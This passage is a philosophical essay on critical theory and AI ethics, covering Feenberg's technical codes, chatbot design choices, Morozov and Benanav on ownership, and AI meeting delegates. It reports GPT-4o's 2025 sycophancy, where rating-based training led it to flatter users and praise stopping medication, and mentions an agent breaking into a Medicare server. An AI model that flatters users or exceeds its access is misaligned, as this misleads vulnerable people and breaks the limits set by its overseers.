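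On Vrousalis's account, AI can more easily take part in domination without being the dominator. If many employers use the same software to screen applicants, a low score at one firm can count against an applicant at the next, and the software partly serves as a regulator. AI could also become the party with power. A system might, for example, control a bank account and hire people to carry out tasks. Its power over them would depend on banks accepting its payments and courts enforcing its contracts, so people could take that power away by changing the rules, however clever the system was.

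On the impersonal account, neither an AI system nor a human manager is the real source of domination. Mau follows Marx in treating capitalists as people who have power only because they represent capital, and an AI manager could represent it just as well. Suppose the software company replaced its CTO with an AI system. If competition had led the human CTO to set the original target, the AI would probably set a similar one. A republican would ask whether the board could dismiss the AI and whether the staff could appeal against its decisions. The developers could not dismiss the human CTO either, but they could go on strike and hope that the CTO, who had to answer for missed deadlines, would give way.

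## Could the same technology be designed to serve other ends?

If a software company replaced its chief technology officer with an AI system, somebody would have to choose the system's goal. They could tell it to maximise merged pull requests, or to keep the reviewers' workload bearable as well. Critical theorists have debated since the 1940s whether technology is harmless in itself, as this choice of goals might suggest. Some thought that technical control is already a form of domination, while others thought that capitalism had built domination into particular machines, which a different society could build differently.

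### Controlling nature and people

Horkheimer and Adorno gave the bleakest account in *Dialectic of Enlightenment*. They criticised instrumental reason, which means reasoning about the best means to an end without asking whether the end is worth pursuing. On their account, people first learned to think this way because they feared nature. To control a river or an animal, people had to attend to what was predictable and useful about it and ignore the rest. They came to treat other people the same way, and finally themselves, suppressing any wish that interfered with the task.

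Horkheimer and Adorno use the example of Odysseus, who wants to hear the Sirens' song without steering towards it and drowning. He plugs his rowers' ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast. The ship gets past, but the rowers never hear the song and Odysseus can't act on it. Horkheimer and Adorno saw this as an early picture of a society in which the masters enjoy art passively and the workers go without it.

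Andrew Feenberg (1996), a philosopher who studied under Marcuse, objects in *Marcuse or Habermas* that criticism this sweeping can't guide anyone who wants to reform technology. He thinks it usually ends in a retreat into art, religion or nature. If control as such is the problem, a chatbot that explains an eviction notice to a tenant is as suspect as one that drafts such notices for a landlord. But Horkheimer and Adorno did not want to return to a time before machines. Delanty and Harris (2021), in *Critical theory and the question of technology*, note that Adorno later saw some promise in radio, though hardly any in television.

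### Marcuse and the meaning of efficiency

Marcuse agreed that technology was not neutral, but he thought people could remake it. His best argument, from an essay on the sociologist Max Weber, concerns efficiency. Engineers define efficiency as the ratio of output to input, a definition that seems to apply equally in any society. But before they can calculate it, somebody has to decide what counts as an input, what counts as waste and who bears the cost.

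Suppose a company compares two ways of answering 100 customers. The first takes 10 hours of staff time and keeps customers waiting for 30 hours in total. The second takes 15 hours of staff time and 10 hours of waiting. If the company counts only the hours it pays for, the first method is more efficient, with 10 answers an hour against about 6.7. If it also counts customers' time, the second is more efficient, with 4 answers an hour against 2.5. Both calculations are correct, but managers will usually prefer the first method because the company doesn't pay for the time customers spend waiting.

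Marcuse went much further, expecting a classless society to develop a new science and technology that would respect nature's own possibilities instead of treating it as raw material. Feenberg illustrates the idea with Frank Lloyd Wright's buildings, which fit into their surroundings. But he thinks hardly anyone now believes in a transformed science, and that the idea has discredited the rest of Marcuse's argument. Delanty and Harris add that Marcuse never explained how such a society would come about and seldom discussed particular devices. The argument about efficiency doesn't depend on any of this, because people can change what they count as a cost without changing physics.

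### Habermas's reply

Habermas answered in 1968, in an essay dedicated to Marcuse on his seventieth birthday. He took from the anthropologist Arnold Gehlen the idea that people have built tools to take over one human function after another, beginning with the work of the hands and legs and ending with that of the brain. If so, technology is a project of the whole human species and not of capitalism, and there is no alternative to it as long as people have their present bodies and must work to live. Habermas thought Marcuse was asking for a brotherly relation to nature, and objected that people can reach an understanding only with one another.

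Habermas worried about technocracy, in which officials treat political questions as technical ones. A ministry that asks experts for the cheapest way to run care homes has already decided, without a debate, what matters in a care home. His remedy was to confine technical reasoning to technical questions, an idea he later developed into his thesis of the colonisation of the lifeworld. The sociologist Ben Agger, who sided with Marcuse, complained in 1976 that this led to political reform within capitalism, which was not Marx's aim.

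Feenberg's objection is more precise. Habermas defines technology as a relation to nature that aims at success, which is so general that it rules out almost nothing, not even the respect for nature that Marcuse wanted. To conclude that technology can't be fundamentally different, Habermas has to add features it acquired under capitalism. Habermas's limit can still help a school decide whether a chatbot should mark essays at all, but not whether a homework chatbot should give pupils the answer or ask them another question.

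### Technical codes

Feenberg keeps Marcuse's claim that social interests shape technology but drops his call for a new science. In *Critical Constructivism*, he uses the term "technical code" for the point where social and technical requirements meet in a design. Once engineers have adopted a code, its social requirements look like ordinary good practice.

The same technology can be designed to serve other ends because engineers usually have several workable designs to choose from. In an interview, McCarthy and Feenberg discuss early refrigerators, which ran on either gas or electricity. Many people thought gas was better. Feenberg says electricity won largely because the electrical industry was more concentrated and had more political influence, and because builders put up new suburbs without gas lines. After that, electric refrigerators were simply the practical choice for engineers.

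A design can favour one group even if nobody is prejudiced. An examiner can give all pupils the same test and mark it fairly, and still favour some of them, because the questions assume a childhood that only some of them had. Feenberg calls this formal bias. Studying the test alone won't reveal the bias, because the unfairness lies in how well the test suits different pupils.

Managers can impose such designs because they have what Feenberg calls operational autonomy, the freedom to make technical choices without answering to the people who live with them, and they tend to choose designs that preserve this freedom. Users and neighbours normally find out what is wrong only after a product is in use. They complain in everyday language, and experts then translate the complaint into a specification. For example, city residents demanded cleaner air, and car makers resisted until the law forced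 them to cut emissions. Limits on exhaust fumes are now in engineering textbooks, and few people remember that they began as a protest. Users can also change a design directly. The French state introduced its Minitel terminals in the 1980s mainly to provide information, but users turned them into a way to message each other.

Feenberg uses the history of car pollution to answer the objection that the public is too ignorant to influence technology. When engineers adopt a sensible demand, the protest ends and people forget it. Doctors can't adopt the demands of people who oppose vaccines, so those protests continue for decades and make the public look foolish. This explains well why failed demands are easier to remember, but it doesn't show how often the public has been right.

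### The choices inside a chatbot

The technology critic Evgeny Morozov makes a similar argument about chatbots in *Socialism After AI*, published in The Ideas Letter at the end of 2025. A company could present a language model as a kind of library. Morozov describes the chat window, which makes the model feel like someone to talk to, as a product decision that encourages attachment. Several other choices that look technical also settle a social question.

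| Choice | A technical reason for it | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Default personality | Most people never change the settings | Whether an adviser behaves like a friend, a clerk or a critic |
| Flattery | Users give agreeable answers high ratings | Whether people who ask for a verdict hear any criticism |
| Memory | Users needn't repeat themselves | Who keeps a record of what people confide, and how hard it is to switch to a competitor |
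| Refusal | Filters prevent some harmful answers | What an adult may ask about, and who decides |
| Pricing | Large models are expensive to run | Who gets the best advice |

Pricing depends on more than cost. In early 2026 OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT for American users of its free plan and its cheapest subscription. Running the model costs money, but that doesn't determine whether poorer users should have to see advertisements or whether a public library should pay for their access.

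A design choice can serve a company's interests without being wrong. Refusing to describe methods of suicide protects a chatbot's users and also protects the company from lawsuits. Every chatbot also needs a default tone, and no tone will please everyone. Feenberg's approach is most useful where a company had another workable design, passed it over because of its own interests, and gave the people affected no say. Flattery by chatbots meets these conditions fairly well, and it became a public issue in 2025.

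### How ChatGPT became a flatterer

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon posted examples of the model praising absurd business plans and congratulating people who said they had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

The company explained on 2 May that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this had weakened the main signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. A simplified example shows how that can happen. Suppose training rewards each answer with the score

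*w* × (raters' score) + (1 − *w*) × (users' score)

where *w* is the weight given to trained raters. An honest answer gets 9 from the raters and 5 from users, while a flattering one gets 6 and 9. If *w* is 0.8, the honest answer wins by 8.2 to 6.6. If an engineer lowers *w* to 0.4, the flattering answer wins by 7.8 to 6.6. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's training is far more complicated. But they show how a company can produce a flatterer without anyone deciding that it should flatter, which makes this a clear case of formal bias. Somebody does have to choose *w*, and that choice affects how honest an adviser millions of people will have.

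Before the release, a few expert testers told OpenAI that the model felt slightly off, but its standard tests looked good and the users who tried it seemed to like it. The company released it anyway. Afterwards, it promised to treat such problems as a reason to stop a launch.

Users had pushed the model toward pleasing answers by privately clicking thumbs-up on the ones they liked. They also pushed it the other way by comparing examples in public and concluding that a chatbot shouldn't behave like this. Only the public complaint resembles the influence Feenberg has in mind, because other people could dispute it and engineers could use it to identify what was wrong. OpenAI could learn from the clicks what people enjoyed, but not what they thought a good adviser should do.

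### The protest that brought GPT-4o back

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. In OpenAI's tests for flattery, the share of sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to less than 6% with GPT-5, but many users found the new model cold. Some missed GPT-4o's help with their writing, and others said they had lost a friend. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised plenty of notice if the company ever removed it again.

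The protesters' dependence on a product is a poor reason to dismiss them. People who depend on a technology often know things about it that its makers don't, and they have more reason than anyone to want a say. In the late 1980s, Americans with AIDS depended on drugs that companies and officials controlled. They learned the science, argued with researchers about how to run trials, and won places on committees that planned them. Feenberg has long treated their protests as an example of democratic influence over technology.

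The comparison also shows that the GPT-4o protesters regained access to the model for paying users but won no part in later decisions about it. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day, though at ChatGPT's size that is hundreds of thousands of people. Many of them protested again, but this time the company kept to its decision.

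OpenAI also said that the earlier complaints had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and had led it to add settings for warmth and enthusiasm. This is translation in Feenberg's sense, since engineers turned a complaint about a lost companion into a control that anyone could adjust. The protesters affected the design, but OpenAI kept its operational autonomy because it decided which complaints to act on and when to retire the old model.

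The protesters were also only some of the people with an interest in GPT-4o. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old Californian who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI, alleging that the model had encouraged him. Other families later brought similar cases. OpenAI denies responsibility. A vote among subscribers on whether to keep GPT-4o would have excluded these families.

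### Who writes a chatbot's rules?

Since 2024, OpenAI has published rules for its models' behaviour, called the Model Spec. These rules already included an instruction not to flatter users when the company released the April update. Publishing them gave critics a standard for judging OpenAI, as immanent critique requires, but didn't stop the company from training a model to flatter users.

Anthropic published a much longer document, which it calls a constitution, in January 2026. In it, Anthropic gives reasons for most of its rules and asks Claude to avoid encouraging kinds of reliance that users wouldn't endorse if they thought about it. Both companies let anyone copy and adapt these texts. But their own employees wrote them, and the companies can change them whenever they like.

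In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Only about half of the ideas in the resulting constitution matched those in Anthropic's own, and the public version put more emphasis on impartiality and on access for disabled people. A small model trained on the public's rules was less biased than one trained on Anthropic's in tests covering nine social categories, and did as well in mathematics and language.

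So members of the public can write rules that work. But Anthropic's researchers chose whom to ask, removed some statements and rewrote others for use in training. Habermas's test for rules would require participants to answer one another's objections, but they voted without discussion. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, about disability rights, to the rules for its Claude 3 models.

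The contract Hollywood writers won after their 2023 strike is closer to a code made by the people it affects. Studios can't require a writer to use AI software, and they must tell writers when they give them AI-generated material. Studios can't change these rules on their own, and breaking them can lead to arbitration. The contract covers only how studios use AI, and has no effect on how OpenAI or Anthropic design it. Chatbot users would find it harder to win such a contract, since most have never met and can't stop work together.

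### Does redesign require a change of ownership?

Many Marxists would expect little from any of this as long as private companies own the models. The history of the Soviet Union suggests that changing the owner isn't enough. Feenberg points out that the Soviets adopted machines and management methods from the capitalist West, along with its top-down control. OpenAI is a smaller example. A non-profit board controlled the company in April 2025, when it trained GPT-4o to please users who rated its answers thumbs up or thumbs down.

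The economist Aaron Benanav wants to change who controls investment. In his plan, set out in *New Left Review* in 2025, firms could not use their earnings to finance expansion. They would apply for funding to Investment Boards of technical experts and elected representatives of workers, consumers and the wider society. The boards would use public data on the likely effects of each proposal to weigh goals such as sustainability and good working conditions as well as efficiency.

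In *Socialism After AI*, Morozov objects that Benanav still treats technology as a neutral tool that better institutions can simply redirect. A board could require AI systems to be fair, private and energy-efficient, and the result could still feel as if somebody had "designed [it] over our heads". People also learn what they want from AI partly by using it, so no board can decide the right values in advance. Morozov would prefer many experiments, such as a city running models for its schools and clinics under rules that residents set, or archivists building models for endangered languages.

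Benanav replies in The Ideas Letter's *A Real Political Economy of Technology* that somebody still has to decide which experiments to pay for. Under his plan, a school could try existing AI tools freely. But if a district wanted its own system, costing 20 to 30 million points of a 100 million point education budget, other schools would have to go without something. He also denies that his boards would fix values in advance, since people would revise those values as they saw what each project did. His remark that AI agents remain "undelivered" soon went out of date, but this doesn't weaken the argument about money, because better AI gives people more reasons to want the same chips and electricity.

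Morozov, in *The Socialist Charcuterie Board*, answers that values lose their meaning for people when they come from a distant committee. He connects the dispute with the one in 1968, arguing that Benanav follows Habermas by leaving technical reasoning to the firms and discussion to the boards, when people also form new values while they work with tools. This is a fair criticism of a strict division between deciding and making. But Morozov admits that he has offered a "mood board" where Benanav wanted blueprints, and he never says who would turn down the city's request if the archivists needed the same computers.

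The media theorist Leif Weatherby thinks both men overlook how closely AI is tied to the economics of maximisation. In *Automate the C-Suite*, published in The Ideas Letter, he argues that automation is spreading upwards from office workers to executives, because machines built to make optimal decisions leave no logical need for executives. He doubts that the change will go smoothly, or perhaps happen at all. His evidence includes an Anthropic experiment in which a model ran a vending machine, gave away a PlayStation as marketing and lost money. Anthropic appointed a second model as the business's chief executive, but it was little help. Even if a better model succeeded in that role, shareholders would still own the company and could tell the model to maximise their returns.

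Weatherby is more useful when he quotes the computer scientist Ben Recht's remark that "you can't optimize a trade-off". A computer can find the best answer for any given *w*, but it can't calculate the right *w*. Public ownership wouldn't remove that choice, though it could change who makes it. Public ownership isn't always necessary either, since car makers cleaned up their exhausts under the same owners once the law required it. Redesign is likely to meet more resistance when the feature people object to also keeps customers paying.

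A few models of the kind Morozov imagines already exist. In September 2025 Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a model trained on text in more than 1,000 languages, including Romansh. Anyone can download it and see what went into it. But it is much less capable than the leading companies' products, which supports Benanav's point about the cost of serious alternatives.

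A company has less power over its users when they can download its model. If OpenAI had released GPT-4o for download, the people who loved it could have kept running it after February 2026. But other people could have kept the April update too, and OpenAI would have had no way to withdraw it.

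## What does critical theory ask that analytic AI ethics does not?

If OpenAI had consulted an analytic ethicist before removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT, the ethicist would probably have asked how much notice users needed, whether the model was putting vulnerable people at risk, and what the company owed users who had grown attached to it. A critical theorist would more likely have asked why so many people had nobody else to talk to, and why one company could end so many attachments on a date it chose. Critical theorists often say that analytic AI ethics, which usually starts from principles, rights and harms, cannot accommodate such questions. Whether they are right depends largely on which analytic philosophers they mean.

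### Four alleged differences

A 1976 American court case can illustrate how critical theory is supposed to differ from analytic AI ethics. General Motors had not hired Black women before 1964. During a recession in the 1970s it dismissed its newest workers first, so the Black women it had hired after 1970 lost their jobs. Emma DeGraffenreid and four others sued. The court pointed out that the company had long employed women, though these women were white, and it refused to treat Black women as a group with a claim of their own.

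Someone who looks at each worker separately will find that General Motors applied the same rule, "last in, first out," to everyone. To see the unfairness, they must compare groups of workers and know why some were hired last. The court was also wrong to ask about women and Black people separately, because Black women could lose on both counts. An ethicist might use this analysis to advise the company or the court, while a critical theorist would hope to use it to help the workers change how the company hires and fires.

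The alleged differences concern the unit of analysis, the role of history, whether the questions themselves are examined, and whether the aim is guidance or social change. *The Ethics of AI* (Mühlhoff, 2025) compares the court's method, in the case that legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw made famous in 1989, with that of software teams who test a product for bias against women, then for bias against Black people, and miss what happens to Black women. But Crenshaw explained the mistake in terms any careful lawyer could follow, which shows that a question can come from critical theory without requiring special methods to answer it.

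### Does AI ethics overlook relations?

Symons and Abumusab write that most AI ethicists, at least in the Anglo-American tradition, hold broadly individualistic ideals and are less inclined to count damage to relationships and institutions as a harm. One of their examples is CarynAI, the chatbot girlfriend. They expect such an ethicist to ask whether Caryn Marjorie controls the use of her likeness, and whether customers understand the service and keep their privacy. Even if every answer is yes, the service might still change what people expect of a partner. They make an exception for feminist philosophers, whom they consider well equipped to address such harms.

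Their generalisation best fits official AI ethics, which companies, governments and professional bodies have mostly written as lists of principles. In 2019, Anna Jobin and colleagues compared 84 of these documents and found transparency in 73 and privacy in 47, but solidarity, which is about what people owe one another, in only 6.

In *The Power of Computer Vision*, Waelen (2023) takes nearly the opposite view, that AI ethics already is a critical theory. She describes a critical theory as one that studies power to free people from domination and tries to change society as well as diagnose it. She argues that the usual principles of AI ethics are really about power. Transparency lets people find out what a company does with their data, and privacy lets them decide who knows what about them. Fairness and accountability limit what others can do to them.

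Waelen mainly discusses software that analyses images, such as facial recognition. She argues that privacy in public places matters because people who can go to a gay bar or a protest without their families finding out are freer to decide how to live. Saying only that cameras threaten privacy leaves out this reason. She proposes asking four things about any AI application: what abilities it takes away, how somebody could use it to control others, how it fits into existing inequalities, and how it shapes people's behaviour and sense of who they are. The ethicist then considers whether each effect makes people less able to follow their own judgement or to shape their own lives.

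These questions are useful, but the argument behind them would count too much as critical theory. By Waelen's definition, medical ethics would be a critical theory too, because rules on informed consent protect patients from the power of doctors and the people who campaigned for them wanted to change medicine. So would John Stuart Mill's case for free speech. Her definition leaves out Horkheimer's claim that abuses come from the way society is organised. She partly concedes this, writing that her framework may help little with systemic problems and that ethicists should turn to the critical tradition itself for those. For example, removing the bias from one dataset does not change the inequality that caused it.

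*Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (Ratti, 2025) puts Waelen's work in the same category as the principles she wants to replace. In both cases, an ethicist compares what an AI system does with a commitment people already hold, whether to fairness or emancipation. Ratti distinguishes this from work on building ethical commitments into a system's data and training. He thinks many critics of AI ethics fault one kind of work for not doing the task of another. For example, an engineer might complain that an essay on the right to an explanation contains no code.

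Waelen (2026) has since objected to any demand for practical results, complaining in *Existentialists wanted* that other researchers seem to value philosophical work on AI only when it ultimately serves ethics. This objection gives critical theorists little support, since they also want their questions to lead to practical results.

### Starting from power

Mühlhoff, a philosopher and mathematician at Osnabrück University, wants to make AI ethics a critical theory, which he thinks it is not yet. A common approach treats AI ethics as applied ethics, in which a philosopher works out what a general theory such as utilitarianism implies for, say, self-driving cars. The best-known result is a long debate about whom a car should hit if it can't avoid hitting somebody. That debate starts after other people have decided that there will be self-driving cars and who will own them. In *Politicizing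 Data*, Asaro (2023) similarly objects that a framework of individual responsibility is a weak basis for social policy.

Mühlhoff proposes "critique first, normativity second", meaning that an ethicist should first ask how people came to accept a technology as normal and who gains from that acceptance, and only then judge whether the technology is good or bad.

The best argument for this order concerns harms that can't be seen by looking at one person's case. Suppose a million people let an app record how they type and also tell it whether they suffer from depression. Each of them has consented and loses very little. But the company can now estimate from typing patterns which other people are depressed, including job applicants who have told nobody. Mühlhoff calls what these applicants lose "predictive privacy". Asking the million users whether they consented won't reveal the problem, because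 their consent made the predictions possible. Mühlhoff compares this to climate change, where harm also builds up from habits that seem harmless one person at a time. Analytic philosophers should be able to accept this argument, since economists have written for a century about deals that harm third parties.

Mühlhoff's *Conclusion* (2025), the book's closing manifesto, replaces the question of whether an AI application is good or bad with questions about who benefits, who gains power, who gets a hearing, and which business model is behind it. Mühlhoff regards the search for bias in AI systems as a free service to the industry unless researchers also challenge companies' reasons for sorting people. On this view, an ambitious ethics aims to align the companies that build and use AI systems, by regulating them, rather than to align the systems with human values.

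I think this last claim is wrong. Even a perfectly public-spirited OpenAI would have needed to find out why an agent looking for health statistics broke into a Medicare server, because a company can want a safe model without knowing how to train one. Mühlhoff also recommends describing AI as an assemblage of people, data and machines, a description "not favoured because it is truer" but because it opens up a critical viewpoint. People who choose descriptions for their political usefulness are likely to miss facts that don't fit, such as the agent's own part in the break-in.

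### Analytic philosophers on structure

Mühlhoff takes the idea of collective responsibility partly from Iris Marion Young, whom analytic political philosophers also read and argue with. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), Young describes Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her flat because a developer is converting the building. The flats she can afford are far from her job, so she buys a car. She then finds a place, but the landlord wants three months' rent as a deposit, which she can't pay because she spent her savings on the car. Sandy may become homeless although nobody has broken a law or treated her especially badly.

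Young called this structural injustice. She thought that everyone who takes part in the housing market shares some responsibility for changing it, even if they have done nothing wrong. How much each person should do depends on how much power they have, how much they benefit, how much they stand to gain from change, and whether they can act with others. A city council or an association of landlords can do more than a single tenant, though tenants have the strongest reason to seek change.

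Sally Haslanger, a philosopher at MIT, has done something similar for ideology. In a 2007 essay she imagines a schoolgirl who wants to wear a crop top and tells her parents that crop tops are cute. She is right by her classmates' standards, so parents who say she is wrong will lose the argument. Haslanger concludes that they have to criticise the shared practice that makes her claim true. Her later work analyses such practices, including how they teach people what to notice and value.

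Young and Haslanger do not fit neatly into either critical theory or analytic philosophy. Young drew on Marx, Habermas and Foucault, and Haslanger, who began in analytic metaphysics, describes some of her work as critical theory. But both argue through definitions, examples and replies to objections, so the analytic style of argument can evidently be used to study social structure.

In *Lecture I*, Lazar (2024) agrees with part of the complaint, saying that analytic political philosophers have hardly revised their picture of social relations to account for computing. Lazar studies software through which people deal with one another, such as search engines, dating apps and chatbots that summarise a colleague's email. The software's owner has power over users because the owner can ban them or bury their messages. The software also gives some users power over others, for instance by making it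 easy to harass strangers. Over time it changes the social structure, including how people find friends and partners.

Lazar thinks it is easier to hold someone responsible for this power than for older kinds of structural power. No one person can change the English language or the housing market, but Mark Zuckerberg could change what billions of people saw by deciding to change Facebook's news feed. Lazar compares such software to an Iago who could come between billions of pairs of people at once. On this account, some models also exercise power themselves. Anthropic's first constitution for Claude gave the model overlapping, unranked principles, so the model had to do much of the interpreting.

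Lazar also criticises writers who think that naming power is enough to condemn it. Courts and parents have power, and most people wouldn't want to abolish either. The lecture starts instead from three stated values: individual liberty, equality in people's relations with one another, and collective self-determination. A company with power over its users might wrongfully interfere with them. It also stands above them, and they are not deciding together how to live. Lazar treats these as reasons for suspicion, but thinks the company's power may still be justified if it serves a good purpose, follows fair procedures, and belongs to someone with the authority to use it.

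Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, cover relations at greater length than most critical theorists have. They include chapters on trust, manipulation, appropriate relationships with AI assistants, cooperation, access and the economy. They warn that testing a model on its own misses what happens when many assistants interact. Most of them worked at Google, which sells such assistants. They write that the future is largely "a product of the choices we make now", and Mühlhoff asks who "we" are in sentences like this. Gabriel and colleagues mention developers, policymakers and the public, but Google's executives had far more influence over Google's assistant than the public did.

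A debate about AI advisers that adapt to their users' values leaves a similar gap. The philosopher Matthieu Queloz objected that these advisers could be used to manipulate people where power is unequal. Lang (2025), in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, replies that the proposed design, "if honored", should rule out interference by third parties. So analytic philosophers do discuss domination, but a critical theorist would also ask why a company that could profit from interfering would honour the design.

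### A meeting of delegates

In 2023 Google announced that its assistant Duet would be able to attend video meetings in a user's place, deliver the user's main points and take notes. Symons and Abumusab ask what would happen if everyone sent one. Suppose an engineering firm lets the ten members of a team send AI delegates to their Monday meeting. Each delegate reads its owner's files and messages, presents the owner's work, answers questions and writes a summary for the owner. After three months nobody attends in person.

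An ethicist who worked from four familiar principles could help this firm a good deal.

| Principle | Question for the firm | A rule that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Do people know when they are dealing with a delegate, and can they refuse to use one? | Delegates identify themselves, and anyone may attend in person without penalty |
| Privacy | Could a delegate reveal that its owner is ill or looking for another job? | Staff choose which files and messages it can read |
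| Fairness | Do some people get better delegates? | The firm provides the same one for everybody |
| Accountability | Who is bound if a delegate agrees to a deadline? | The owner, after confirming it |

The firm could adopt these rules within a week, and they would prevent many disputes. But the team might still be worse off than before.

All ten have the same permission to stay away, but not all of them can use it without risk. A respected senior engineer can miss six meetings without anyone minding, while a newcomer on probation may seem uncommitted. Haslanger's crop top example applies here, because telling the newcomer not to worry is bad advice in a firm where turning up counts as commitment. The advantage could later reverse if managers begin to settle things over lunch, and the people who aren't invited are the ones sending their software to the Monday meeting. A careful analytic ethicist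 would ask about all this, since philosophers have long distinguished formal permission from real opportunity.

The ethicist should also ask what the meeting did for junior staff. They used to hear how an experienced colleague told a client that a design wouldn't work, and a manager might remember who had asked a good question. Nobody had listed these benefits among the meeting's purposes, so nobody wanted a delegate that preserved them. In 2023 the economists Natalia Emanuel, Emma Harrington and Amanda Pallais reported that software engineers who sat near their teammates received about 18% more feedback on their code. Younger and newer staff gained the most, while experienced engineers wrote less code. The study was about desks rather than meetings and did not rely on critical theory, but it suggests that when a senior engineer saves an hour, a junior may lose a chance to learn.

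Analytic philosophers can also explain how the team got here even though everyone agreed to every step. Suppose attending takes 3 points' worth of a person's time and gives each of the nine others 1 point's worth of help, even if they only read the notes. If all ten attend, each gets 9 − 3 = 6 points. Someone who stays away while the rest attend gets 9. Staying away is 3 points better whatever the others do, so everyone stays away and gets 0. Gabriel and colleagues include collective action problems like this among the risks of AI assistants. The usual solution is a rule that binds everybody, such as one in-person meeting a month.

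Ownership of the record is a harder problem. After a year, the firm has a searchable account of how each engineer weighs costs and risks. It could use that record to train a system that does part of the senior engineers' work, which would weaken their position when they next asked for a raise. A rule about which files a delegate may read doesn't address this problem, and consent means little if refusing makes someone harder to employ. Marx's account of dead labour fits this case well, but Lazar's framework also covers it, as a change in the balance of power between the staff and the firm.

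### Questions about the questions

In this case, critical theorists also examine the idea of a meeting that the firm took for granted. The delegate's designers treated a meeting as an exchange of information, in which people make their points and need a summary of everyone else's. After a year with delegates, staff may think of meetings this way too, and regard the conversation before the agenda as wasted time.

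The calculation about attendance assumed that each person's presence was worth 1 point to each colleague. If people forget what they used to get from one another and put the value at a third of a point, a full meeting comes to 9 × ⅓ − 3 = 0, no better than an empty one. In a staff survey, nobody would say they missed the old meetings. Critical theorists ask how people came to have the preferences that such a calculation starts from. Some analytic philosophers do too, including Jon Elster, whose 1983 book is about people who stop wanting what they can't have. But critics of ideology start with this question, while a standard check on consent or fairness doesn't require anyone to ask it.

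A critical theorist would also ask what happens to the ten hours a week that the team saves. If the firm raises its targets, the staff will spend those hours on more work. An ethicist hired to make the firm's delegates fair may never hear about the targets, because the question "How can we use delegates responsibly?" assumes that the firm will use them. The staff might have preferred fewer meetings or a shorter week. The four rules in the table could make those preferences harder to bring up, because managers can point to the rules as proof that they have taken ethics seriously.

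The clearest difference in kind is that Mühlhoff expects ethicists to examine their own part in the arrangement, including whether their advice helps to keep it going. This goes further than noticing that a question leaves out some options, which any good philosopher can do. Analytic ethicists can examine their own part too, but their usual methods don't require it, and those who work for the firm have a reason not to.

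### What should the firm do on Monday?

The manager still has to decide whether people must attend. Asking who benefits will show that delegates help a parent who would otherwise miss the meeting but deprive a junior engineer of a chance to learn, though this doesn't settle whose interest should give way. Analytic ethicists have much more practice at weighing such claims. They might suggest that everyone meet in person once a month during school hours, that senior engineers spend some of the time they save on teaching, and that the firm not train software on the record without the team's agreement. An ethicist who won't make any judgement until the critique is finished may have nothing to suggest until delegates are already in common use.

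Analytic philosophers are also usually better at stating what their conclusions depend on. A manager who disagrees with Lazar can say which of the three values to reject, or argue that delegates don't threaten any of them. Mühlhoff, by contrast, writes that the book is meant for a sympathetic audience, not to persuade sceptics. That doesn't suit an author who wants stronger regulation, since laws often need votes from people who start out unconvinced. It also makes mistakes harder to find, because sympathetic readers are the least likely to object. Some people who work with critical theory are more explicit. Waelen says exactly what she means by autonomy, so a reader can question whether shaping one's own life story matters as much as she thinks.

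But authors can state only the premises they have noticed. An ethicist might set out every assumption about consent and privacy without realising that they had also assumed something about what meetings are for. A junior engineer who no longer learns anything from the Monday meeting might notice sooner. In Germany, works councils elected by employees have a legal say over technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance, which would probably include software that records every meeting. The council could raise the junior engineer's complaint, and the firm could not introduce the delegates without the council's agreement or a decision from a conciliation board.

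## How well do critical theory's own claims stand up?

Mühlhoff wrote for sympathetic readers, but critical theory has also had many unsympathetic ones, including some within the Frankfurt School. Most of their objections are older than AI and concern the method itself. If that method is faulty, critics who rely on it will make the same mistakes about chatbots that earlier critics made about factories and films.

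### If reason is corrupt, who is speaking?

Habermas charged that Horkheimer and Adorno undermined their own argument, and Pickford (2025) breaks this charge into three steps in *Reason and Self-Reflection in Dialectic of Enlightenment*. When Horkheimer and Adorno assert something, they are using reason to get at the truth. But they assert that every use of reason serves power rather than truth. So they contradict their own statement by making it, like somebody who says "I am mute." Habermas called this a performative contradiction. Presenting the argument as a history of reason doesn't avoid it, just as a habitual liar's explanation of how he came to lie gives listeners no reason to believe it.

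Pickford points out that the charge works only if a statement can't be true and serve power at once. A landlord's lawyer, for example, may describe the law accurately to frighten a tenant. Horkheimer and Adorno also anticipated the problem. In a short dialogue in their book, one speaker accuses the other of self-contradiction, and the other calls the contradiction "a response to the objective contradiction of society".

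Honneth reads *Dialectic of Enlightenment* as an attempt to show familiar institutions in a new light, partly through exaggeration. Freyenhagen (2024), in *Why Professor Habermas would fail a class on "Dialectic of Enlightenment"*, imagines a teacher marking Habermas's essay as coursework and defends the book as a kind of self-therapy. On this reading, Horkheimer and Adorno were trying to shake a comfortable belief that modern society is the high point of moral progress. Freyenhagen also introduced the Berlin Journal of Critical Theory's *Dialectic of Enlightenment at 80* (2025), a special issue whose contributors mostly argue that Habermas was wrong to separate the book's claims from its style.

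These replies make the book more interesting, but they don't help a critic of AI much. Pickford notes that Honneth's reading leaves unclear how a new way of seeing leads to a judgement that is true or false. A job applicant rejected by a screening program needs someone to show that the program was unfair, and exaggerating won't show that.

Critics can avoid the contradiction by making a more modest claim, that power has distorted some reasoning and that other reasoning can find out where. Gonen and Goldberg, for example, used statistics to show that a statistical correction had left the old link between "nurse" and women in place. Most criticism of AI needs only this modest claim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Amy Allen reads even *Dialectic of Enlightenment* in a milder way, as a warning that reason and power are always entangled.

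### Explaining a cause by its effects

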